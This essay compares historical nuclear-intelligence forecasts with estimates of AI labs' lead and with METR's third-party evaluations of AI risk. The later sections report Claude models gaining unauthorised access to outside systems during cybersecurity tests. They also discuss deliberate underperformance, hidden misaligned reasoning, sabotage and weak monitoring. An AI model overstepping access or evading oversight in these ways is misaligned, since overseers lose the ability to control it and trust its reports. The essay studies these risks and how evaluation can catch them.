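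Evidence against this had arrived in December 1946, when a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, recalled this as the lead his intelligence section had been waiting for, because such calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year.

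In the June 1947 report, the analysts took the calcium as a sign that the Soviets were building two large plutonium reactors. They then decided that the known uranium reserves could not support a project of that size, trusting the old surveys over the factory's output.

They were also inconsistent about whether uranium limited the date of the first Soviet bomb or only the number of bombs. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could make but left the date of the first one unchanged. If a lack of ore was delaying the first bomb, more ore should have brought the date forward. A year later, a State Department official's note on the latest estimate put Soviet uranium production at 570 to 850 tons of oxide a year. More than four-fifths came from outside the Soviet Union, mainly Saxony and Czechoslovakia,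 so surveys of Soviet territory had become a poor guide to supply.

The analysts made little allowance for outside help. They knew that German specialists were refining uranium near Moscow, but judged that the shortage of ore cancelled out any advantage from them or from espionage. In July 1950, months after the British had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who had spied for Moscow, the CIA still believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, which would explain at most about half of the CIA's error of almost four years.

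In one respect the analysts would have done better to assume that the Soviets were copying the Americans. The State Department note cited definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. With heavy-water reactors alone, the Soviets could not have had enough plutonium before mid-1951. The Americans had used graphite instead at Hanford, but there were not even "low grade rumors" of suitable graphite in the Soviet Union. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, had told Stalin in 1946 that it would use graphite because that was quicker.

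### After the test

The CIA repeated its mid-1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet nuclear test, and again on 20 September, three weeks after it. Burr recounts in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* that on 9 September the agency's own director had told Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific and had listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause. The September repetition happened because the office that wrote the estimates was out of touch with the people analysing radioactive debris from the test, not because of mirror-imaging.

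In October the CIA issued a corrected version, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949). It contrasted the test with the agency's earliest possible date, mid-1950, and did not mention mid-1953. Hillenkoetter had defended the agency to Congress in the same way eight days earlier.

Other officials now made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviets. That same month, Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could hit targets in the north-western United States with atomic bombs. According to Burr, the Soviets could still deliver very few of these bombs at the end of 1951, and large-scale production began only in 1953.

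### Pride or poor evidence

Houghton's explanation, industrial pride, fits Groves, whose reasons are on record, but it fits the CIA less well. Analysts who thought Soviet industry was hopeless would have doubted that it could use so much calcium. The CIA's analysts instead inferred two large reactors from the calcium and objected only that there was too little ore. Britain had no plant like Hanford to be proud of, yet its Joint Intelligence Committee made a similar mistake. In July 1948 it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, mainly because it thought uranium was scarce.

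Steury puts more weight on how the CIA worked. Its estimates office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. The office was preoccupied with Berlin and with Soviet intentions more broadly. He also suggests that analysts trained as scientists may have been uncomfortable with reports from secret sources. This helps explain why nobody challenged the uranium figures for so long. But the calcium reports did reach the analysts, so a better flow of information would not have been enough.

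In a later book, *The Nuclear Spies* (2019), Houghton himself blamed the way intelligence was organised. He argued that the United States had judged the German programme correctly because Groves controlled all atomic intelligence, and failed with the Soviet one after that system was broken up. Jackson and colleagues, who reviewed the book, were not persuaded, because the Americans had learned the truth about Germany by invading it and questioning its scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. One reviewer, Joshua Rovner, added that a powerful intelligence chief might only have strengthened the false consensus. The scientists who expected an earlier Soviet bomb had by then lost their influence, partly because they wanted international control of atomic energy.

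Mirror-imaging explains Groves's error well but only partly explains the CIA's. The CIA's larger mistake was relying too heavily on a single poor estimate of uranium supply.

### China in 1964

On 26 August 1964, US intelligence agencies approved the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion*. Satellite photographs taken earlier that month had convinced them that a site at Lop Nor, in western China, was for nuclear tests and could be ready in about two months. They still judged that China would probably not test a device until after the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October, 51 days after the estimate was approved.

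The agencies doubted that China had enough plutonium. The only production reactor they had found, at Baotou, had started up in late 1963 at the earliest, and they thought China would need at least 18 months from then to prepare a device. That made mid-1965 the earliest date for a device, unless there was another reactor they had not found or China had obtained material from abroad.

But the Chinese device used enriched uranium. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, explains that Washington had expected plutonium because the earlier nuclear powers had all begun with it. This was a looser form of mirror-imaging, since the analysts generalised from all the nuclear powers and not only from the United States. The expectation was a reasonable starting point, and the discovery of the Baotou reactor seemed to confirm it.

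Analysts had also seen the plant that made the uranium. *The Chinese Test*, a State Department intelligence memorandum that Thomas Hughes wrote two weeks after the explosion, explains why they had dismissed it. Photographs from 1959 and 1963 showed a gaseous diffusion building at Lanzhou, but analysts judged both times that it was not operating. Most experts also thought that one building could not enrich uranium enough for a weapon. Hughes still found the available explanations "only just feasible". He thought China might have a hidden plant for electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had abandoned and Iraq would later choose.

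The analysts would have been right about the date if they had relied more on what an American team would do. They wrote that it was "incongruous" to bring a test site so close to completion without a device nearly ready, and that it made little technical sense to install instruments more than a few weeks ahead. But they explained this away by arguing that Chinese programmes often advanced unevenly and that Lop Nor was remote enough to need a long preparation. These were sensible attempts to avoid mirror-imaging, but they led the analysts to the wrong date.

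Earlier estimates had been more accurate. In 1962 the Air Force dissented from a draft that put the test some years after 1963, and instead predicted a test in 1963 or 1964. In the *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963), the agencies wrote that a normal number of difficulties would delay a test until late 1964 or 1965. After seeing the satellite photographs of August 1964, the agencies should have been more confident of that range, but they moved the likely date to after the end of 1964.

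In September the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that the evidence still favored a later date unless China had an undiscovered reactor, which shows that they were still thinking about plutonium. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not wait for them to change their minds. On 29 September he announced that a test might occur soon, to soften its effect on world opinion. The announcement carried little risk, so it was worth making even if the agencies were right that a test that year was unlikely.

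### India in 1998

India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so by 1998 the question was whether it would choose to test again. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which came to power in March 1998, had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". India began a series of tests on 11 May, and US intelligence gave no warning.

The CIA's director asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to investigate. Jeremiah told reporters that intelligence officials and policymakers had both assumed that the BJP would behave as Americans would. They expected the party to drop a campaign promise once it faced the realities of office, and could not see why it would give up economic benefits by testing. But Jeremiah thought the party had reason to move quickly, because its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

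This was mirror-imaging about motives, a mistake analysts could make without secret information. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) quotes a scholar who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that spring that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States by "going openly nuclear".

Analysts also had other reasons to expect restraint. India had not tested for 24 years. In late 1995, American diplomats protested after satellites detected test preparations, and no test followed. In April 1998, Indian leaders told American officials that they were reviewing their security policy and were unlikely to act rashly. Even an analyst who assumed nothing about Indian politicians could have thought a test that May quite unlikely.

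India also hid its preparations well, because the 1995 protest had shown it what the satellites could see. Clark (2021) describes how crews at the test site worked at night, returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn and covered the shafts with netting. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names. The United States had only one analyst regularly assigned to the problem. Jeremiah said the surprise was "about equal" parts intelligence failure and Indian success.

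Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts on a country whenever it went through a major political change, and having some analysts argue for a different conclusion from the same evidence. His proposals would probably have helped more with India than with China in 1964, when the analysts considered several alternatives and still chose the wrong one. He doubted that better intelligence would have let the United States prevent India's tests.

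### How long an AI leader keeps its lead

In AI, the equivalent question is how long the leading American companies will stay ahead of Chinese developers and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The usual measure is the lag between the leader reaching a level of performance and a rival matching it. By this measure, the Soviet Union was 49 months behind the United States on the atomic bomb, while the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb implied a lag of eight years.

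Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made an estimate like Groves's. In May 2024 he told CNBC that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. That December he told ABC News that China had caught up remarkably in six months, and that he had expected American restrictions on chip sales to hold it back. He had assumed that a rival would need the leader's resources. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1.

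Schmidt's correction may have gone too far, as the Air Force's did in 1949. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that another DeepSeek model, V3, performed close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei supported the chip restrictions, so he had an interest in the argument, but he also gave a reason followers can manage with less. He guessed that the cost of reaching any given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year.

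In a simple model, if the cost falls by a factor f each year and a follower can spend 1/k of what the leader spent, it catches up with that level after

ln k / ln f years.

If the cost of a capability falls fourfold each year, a follower with a quarter of the leader's budget is one year behind, and one with a tenth is about 20 months behind. Groves-style reasoning treats the leader's cost as fixed, so the wait looks much longer, or even endless.

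The research group Epoch AI found in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (November 2024) that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2026, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated a general lag of about three months for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

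| Date | Estimate by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Schmidt | China and the United States | 2–3 years |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | 5–22 months |
| January 2025 | Amodei | DeepSeek-V3 and American models | 7–10 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models | About 3 months |

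These figures do not form a single trend, because they cover different groups of models and different skills. A shorter lag in 2026 does not mean that a longer estimate for 2024 was wrong. The two latest estimates are also compatible, because a model can be close to the leaders on general tests and further behind at hacking. Raschka compared Kimi only with publicly available models, so Kimi may be further behind the strongest systems inside the companies.

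Of the earlier estimates, only Schmidt's looks like a clear error, and by his own account he had overestimated the effect of the chip restrictions. But falling costs probably don't explain all of the present gap. In the simple model, a follower three months behind would have to spend about 70% as much as the leader. If Moonshot spends much less, it must be making up the difference in some other way, perhaps by using published research or by training on the answers of other companies' models. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had some evidence of DeepSeek doing the latter, which would have saved DeepSeek work, as espionage did for the Soviets. Kimi may also do better on tests than in ordinary use.

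A company's resources are also a poor guide to how far open-weight models trail. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, twice as far behind as Kimi, although Amazon can buy the chips that the United States restricts for Chinese companies. The gap therefore depends partly on which companies choose to release their best work.

A government turns a lag into an assurance when it treats the lag as time to prepare. If it takes Epoch's figure to mean six months' protection against the next advance in hacking, it assumes that this advance will spread no faster than earlier ones. The nuclear lag shortened after 1949. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet device was much less powerful and used a different design, but the first comparable Soviet test, in November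 1955, still came only three years after the American one.

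## What the estimators could not see

Analysts resort to mirror-imaging when they lack evidence, and the remedy depends on why they lack it. If someone is hiding the evidence, analysts need spies, satellites or inspectors. If nobody has looked for it, they only need to think of looking and have the staff to do it. If a company holds it lawfully and has no duty to share it, they need the company's consent or a law that requires disclosure.

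In most of the well-known nuclear intelligence failures, including the Soviet Union, China, India and Iraq, analysts had some evidence against their view, but nothing specific enough to overturn it. The Bitterfeld calcium, for instance, was evidence of a large Soviet programme but didn't indicate where the uranium would come from.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to account for the uranium Iraq had declared. They found nothing missing. US agencies usually estimated that Iraq was five to ten years away from a bomb.

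After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, a team photographed Iraqi trucks carrying away calutrons, large machines that enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation. In July, Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme far larger than outsiders had suspected. American planners had begun the air war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors eventually found more than 20.

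Iraq had hidden a great deal, but nobody had looked for some of the evidence. The IAEA's job was to check declared material, so its inspectors had not entered undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha near the ones they visited. Western agencies were watching for purchases of centrifuge parts and did not expect Iraq to revive an enrichment method that the United States had given up decades earlier.

The agencies were wrong about what Iraq was doing, but nobody can say whether they were wrong about when it would have a bomb, because the war ended the programme. Some inspectors thought Iraq had been a year or two from a bomb. If Hymans is right that mismanagement had already ruined the project, the estimate of five to ten years may have been about right. But the agencies remembered that they had missed a large programme.

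### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. A National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade. Most of the agencies thought the rebuilding had begun around December 1998, when UN inspectors left the country. After the invasion of March 2003, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had not tried to restart it. There was no programme for the invasion to stop, so the invasion doesn't excuse the forecast.

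The agencies had little direct evidence. A Senate inquiry later found that after 1998 the United States had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes. The 2002 NIE admitted that the agencies lacked specific information on many important points, but attributed this to Iraqi concealment. The agencies judged that they were "seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" and cited the discoveries made after the Gulf War to show how much Iraq could hide. Before 1991, analysts had drawn the opposite conclusion from a lack of evidence, assuming that Iraq had no large enrichment programme because they saw no sign of one.

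A little probability theory shows what they should have made of the silence. Let π be the chance, before anyone looks, that a programme exists, and let m be the chance that a real programme would escape detection. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a programme exists becomes

πm / (πm + 1 − π)

Suppose there is an even chance that a country has a secret programme. If only one real programme in ten would escape detection, a search that finds nothing cuts that chance to 9%. If nine in ten would escape, it cuts the chance only to 47%. The discoveries of 1991 showed that the share escaping detection was much higher than analysts had thought, so analysts were right to stop treating an empty search as reassuring. But that share can't exceed 100%, so on these assumptions an empty search can never make a programme more likely than it seemed before the search.

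Much of the confidence of 2002 therefore came from Saddam Hussein's record, which shaped how analysts interpreted ambiguous evidence. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were better suited to artillery rockets, which turned out to be their purpose. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995. The past concealment that his defection helped to expose made a deeper impression than his statement that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons.

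Finding nothing also becomes stronger evidence of absence as people search harder. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by early March 2003 the IAEA had made more than 200 inspections without finding a revived nuclear programme. If a real programme had a 30% chance of escaping that search too, an analyst who had put the probability of a programme at 47% should have lowered it to 21%.

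In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Jervis (2010) doubts that better analysis would have produced the right answer about Iraq. He thinks it would have made the analysts less certain without changing their basic conclusion. He also rejects the popular explanation that the Bush administration pressured them into that conclusion. But he criticises intelligence analysts in general for not asking what evidence they should expect to see if they were right, and for ignoring its absence. The United States could also have prioritised recruiting sources inside Iraq during the 1990s, although Jervis is unsure how much that would have achieved.

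Less certainty would still have been an improvement. Before the war, the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had the same evidence as the other agencies, declined to predict when Iraq might complete "activities it does not now see happening". That was a better answer than "probably within the decade".

### Israel's reactor

Analysts can also lack evidence already held elsewhere in their own government. Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in the late 1950s with French help. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the site in 1958, but US agencies did not conclude that it was a reactor until late 1960. On 21 December that year, Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, acknowledged the reactor and described it as peaceful.

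In January 1961, a committee of US intelligence agencies reviewed the failure. It found that parts of the government had held enough information to raise suspicions much earlier, but officials had not passed it on or followed it up properly. Analysts had also discounted rumours of a reactor and of French involvement because they doubted that Israel could manage such a project without help from the United States or its allies. Israel had been secretive, at one point describing the site as a textile plant, but the Americans could have overcome much of that secrecy by comparing their own files.

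Finding the reactor at Dimona did not reveal its purpose. American scientists visited it several times in the 1960s, under conditions that Israel largely set, and reported no sign of weapons work. Israel repeatedly deceived them, according to *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018), which describes a two-year project on eight cases of nuclear and missile proliferation.

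Sokolski argues that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason the United States failed to act against a nuclear programme, which seems to contradict the emphasis on missing information. Officials had good evidence about Israel and Pakistan but gave priority to other aims. By contrast, the White House acted quickly on early signs from South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s.

But he was asking why governments fail to act, not why estimates are wrong. His eight cases do not include the Soviet Union or Iraq, where the estimates were badly wrong. He also acknowledges that US intelligence missed the early construction of a reactor in Syria and South Africa's preparation of a nuclear test site in 1977. Better information makes an assurance more likely to be right, but it doesn't ensure that a government will act if the assurance proves wrong.

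### What METR took on trust

AI evaluators have a different problem, because the company they are assessing owns most of the evidence. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed the assumptions it needed to make and what OpenAI had told it. It accepted OpenAI's statements as true without verifying them.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide information or distort the tests | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
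| The model was not much better than earlier ones at deliberately underperforming or tampering | Its measured abilities fitted the trend for the computing power used in training, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
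| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it carry out security-critical functions without some human oversight |
| METR's upper limit for progress over the next six months was reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about the assumptions behind it |

The first four rows contain eight separate assertions. If each had an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be 15% (1 − 0.98⁸). The real figure could be higher or lower, because many false statements would not weaken the conclusion, and a company that misleads an evaluator about one thing may well mislead it about others. But when METR called a danger "unlikely", it had to allow for the chance that OpenAI was mistaken or untruthful as well as the chance that METR's own tests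 were wrong.

METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning and found no sign that the model was underperforming on purpose, though it called this evidence weak. Eight days into the work, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally run the tests again. An outsider could not easily have discovered this, so METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation to learn of it.

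OpenAI also had the right to review the text. By informal agreement, its staff checked only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Better access, with conditions

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. They received a draft for information a week before publication, but had no right to approve the final report.

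METR acknowledged that the companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and that it told readers about a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explained that it needs good working relationships with them, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way.

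Any company could also withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. Nothing suggests that one did, but a company that disliked its results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the option could make the industry look safer than it is. If METR had named every company that started, readers could at least have taken a departure as a warning.

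As models have improved, METR has become less able to assess them without relying on what companies tell it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with ordinary progress, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported that reading. By September, METR (2026) based its assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, and used its own tests only as a supplement. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

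### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. Its methods suited a company acting in good faith, but METR acknowledged that they would not work against a developer determined to game the review.

In May 2026, METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Besides criticizing the weak staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It kept its criticism in an updated review that considered Anthropic's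 planned changes.

METR accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had automated any key field of research. This argument from silence is fairly good, because so many people had used the model that someone would probably have noticed. It doesn't work for a model that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't observe what the model does.

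Anthropic's second report under its current policy, *Risk Report* (2026), followed in August. One section covers the risk that misaligned models will cause serious harm. Anthropic had raised that risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

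Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment confidently, and they were not sure Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than a reader of that version would have concluded.

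The two versions, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a speed-up above two was plausible. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

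METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The private evidence made this possibility easier to see.

### A cooperating company and a hostile state

A reasonable reply is that AI evaluators are much better placed than the CIA was in 1948, when the Soviet government gave the agency no inside access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and office space.

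METR had by then spent weeks inside the company, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included some fifteen interviews. The staff also saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and a forecast of how a future model would perform.

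Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one sudden jump in otherwise steady progress could explain the results from the public models alone. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

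Companies also disclose things that embarrass them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, lists several. For example, Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, let unmonitored agents work with access to sensitive resources, and exposed models' reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. In November 2025, METR accepted OpenAI's assurance that it had put no direct pressure of this kind on its model. Anthropic's disclosure shows why such an assurance needs checking, even when the company is honest.

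A cooperative company reveals far more than a hostile state does, but American agencies could learn about the Soviet Union without its permission, for example by collecting fallout by plane. AI evaluators have few such methods. They can test models that companies have released, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations done without company involvement, all of Chinese models. Evaluators can't learn anything from such tests about a stronger model that a company hasn't released.

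Israel is therefore a closer comparison than the Soviet Union or Iraq. It was a friendly state that admitted American visitors, controlled what they saw and misled them. There is no evidence that any AI company has treated METR this way, and six people with internal access could discover far more than scientists on a guided tour. But friendliness alone did not make the visits to Dimona reliable. The visitors also needed the power to choose where to look and some independent information to check what they heard.

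Even an honest company can be unaware of what is in its own files. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some relevant ones. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and discovered a fourth incident among them.

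That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and occurred in January, the month before Anthropic's first risk report. Nobody had hidden it, and neither the company nor METR could have taken it into account in the spring. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A company's statement that it knows of no contrary evidence deserves much more weight after such a search, so an evaluator should ask how the company looked as well as what it found. Anthropic discovered this incident just by preparing to answer an outsider's request, which is a good argument for making such requests routinely.

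Giving evaluators access to evidence does not always inform their readers. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing a method for faster research could bring a dangerous capability closer. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

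Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, and a company can choose a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing.

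METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have weighed it differently, as the State Department's intelligence bureau did with the evidence on Iraq. One way to protect trade secrets and still allow disagreement would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator, who could publish a dissent without revealing the details.

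## Breaks in the trend and the missile estimates

Even an evaluator who has seen all of a company's evidence can be surprised by an event that the model behind the estimate didn't account for. In technology forecasts, the surprise is often a trend break, a change in the pace or route of progress that you couldn't predict by extrapolating from past data. AI models' hacking ability jumped in this way in spring 2026.

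Estimators often exclude trend breaks from their forecasts. METR did so in November 2025 with the condition "if trends hold". In 1993, a study for the Pentagon's missile defence organisation put the probability of new intercontinental missile threats over roughly the next decade at "quite low", provided that current trends continued. A reader judging such an assurance also has to account for the risk that the trend will break.

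### The risk outside the condition

Let b be the chance of a trend break within the window, p0 the risk that the capability arrives without one, and p1 the risk that it arrives with one. The total risk is

(1 − b)·p0 + b·p1

Suppose an evaluator puts the risk at 1% if trends hold, but there is a 20% chance of a break, which would raise the risk to 30%. The total risk is then (0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 6.8%. These values are illustrative, but they show that the stated 1% may contribute little to the total. Even if more testing reduced it to zero, the total would still be 6%. Under the C/L rule, a precaution that costs 5% of the loss looks wasteful at a risk of 1% and worthwhile at 6.8%.

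The formula has the same form as one in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which deals with flawed arguments. Suppose scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times their figure. A trend break differs from a flawed argument because it can make an assurance wrong even when the argument for it was sound.

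One objection is that a break in the trend could just as easily slow progress. Ord and colleagues reply that a risk already close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. The same reasoning makes confident warnings less certain. Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 70% chance of arriving if the trend holds, but there is a 20% chance of a break that would cut this to 10%. The overall chance is then 58%.

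### A flat assurance

In November 1995, US intelligence agencies issued the estimate NIE 95-19, the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995). Its main judgment was that no country other than the declared nuclear powers would develop or acquire a ballistic missile that could threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada within 15 years. Unlike many who give such assurances, the agencies named the decision they wanted to inform, which was whether to build missile defences. A year later, Arlen Specter, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that some in the administration had used the estimate as a basis for deferring a defence system.

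Further into the text, the agencies were less certain, though they did not soften their main judgment. They called the likelihood that a developing country would build an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range of more than 5,500 km, "low" rather than zero. They described foreign help as a "wild card". They also gave a date for a break in the trend, saying that North Korea might have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km as early as 2010 if its programme was more aggressive than they thought likely and moved faster than they thought possible.

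*Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the intelligence agencies had overstated the certainty of their estimate and had not identified its critical assumptions. The agencies had assumed, for example, that no country would sell an ICBM and that developing one required about five years of flight tests. They had also left out alternative political and economic futures. Two years before the estimate, the CIA had told Congress only that the probability of a new threat within 15 years was "low".

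A panel of outsiders led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also reviewed the estimate, and the CIA released the panel's findings in December 1996 as *NIE 95-19* (1996). The panel found no sign of political pressure and thought the technical case was stronger than the agencies had presented it. China, for example, had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs. But the panel also found that the agencies had not asked what would happen if an adversary took an approach they didn't expect. It wanted a standing "red team" of inventive engineers to look for such approaches.

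It also pointed out that 15 years is a very long time in international affairs. In 1986, most people would have thought it ridiculous to predict that the Soviet Union would disappear within five years. If a trend break has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one is about 2.5% over six months and 54% over 15 years (1 − 0.95¹⁵). A reader can therefore almost ignore the condition that the trend continues when an assurance covers a short period, but that condition may be the most important part of an assurance that covers a long one.

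### Five years from a decision

The Gates panel had still agreed that a home-built ICBM from a developing country was unlikely before 2010, and Republicans in Congress arranged another review. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, reported in July 1998. Its nine members unanimously concluded that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means. They estimated ten years for Iraq. They also warned that the United States might not know of the decision for several of those years, which would leave it less time to prepare.

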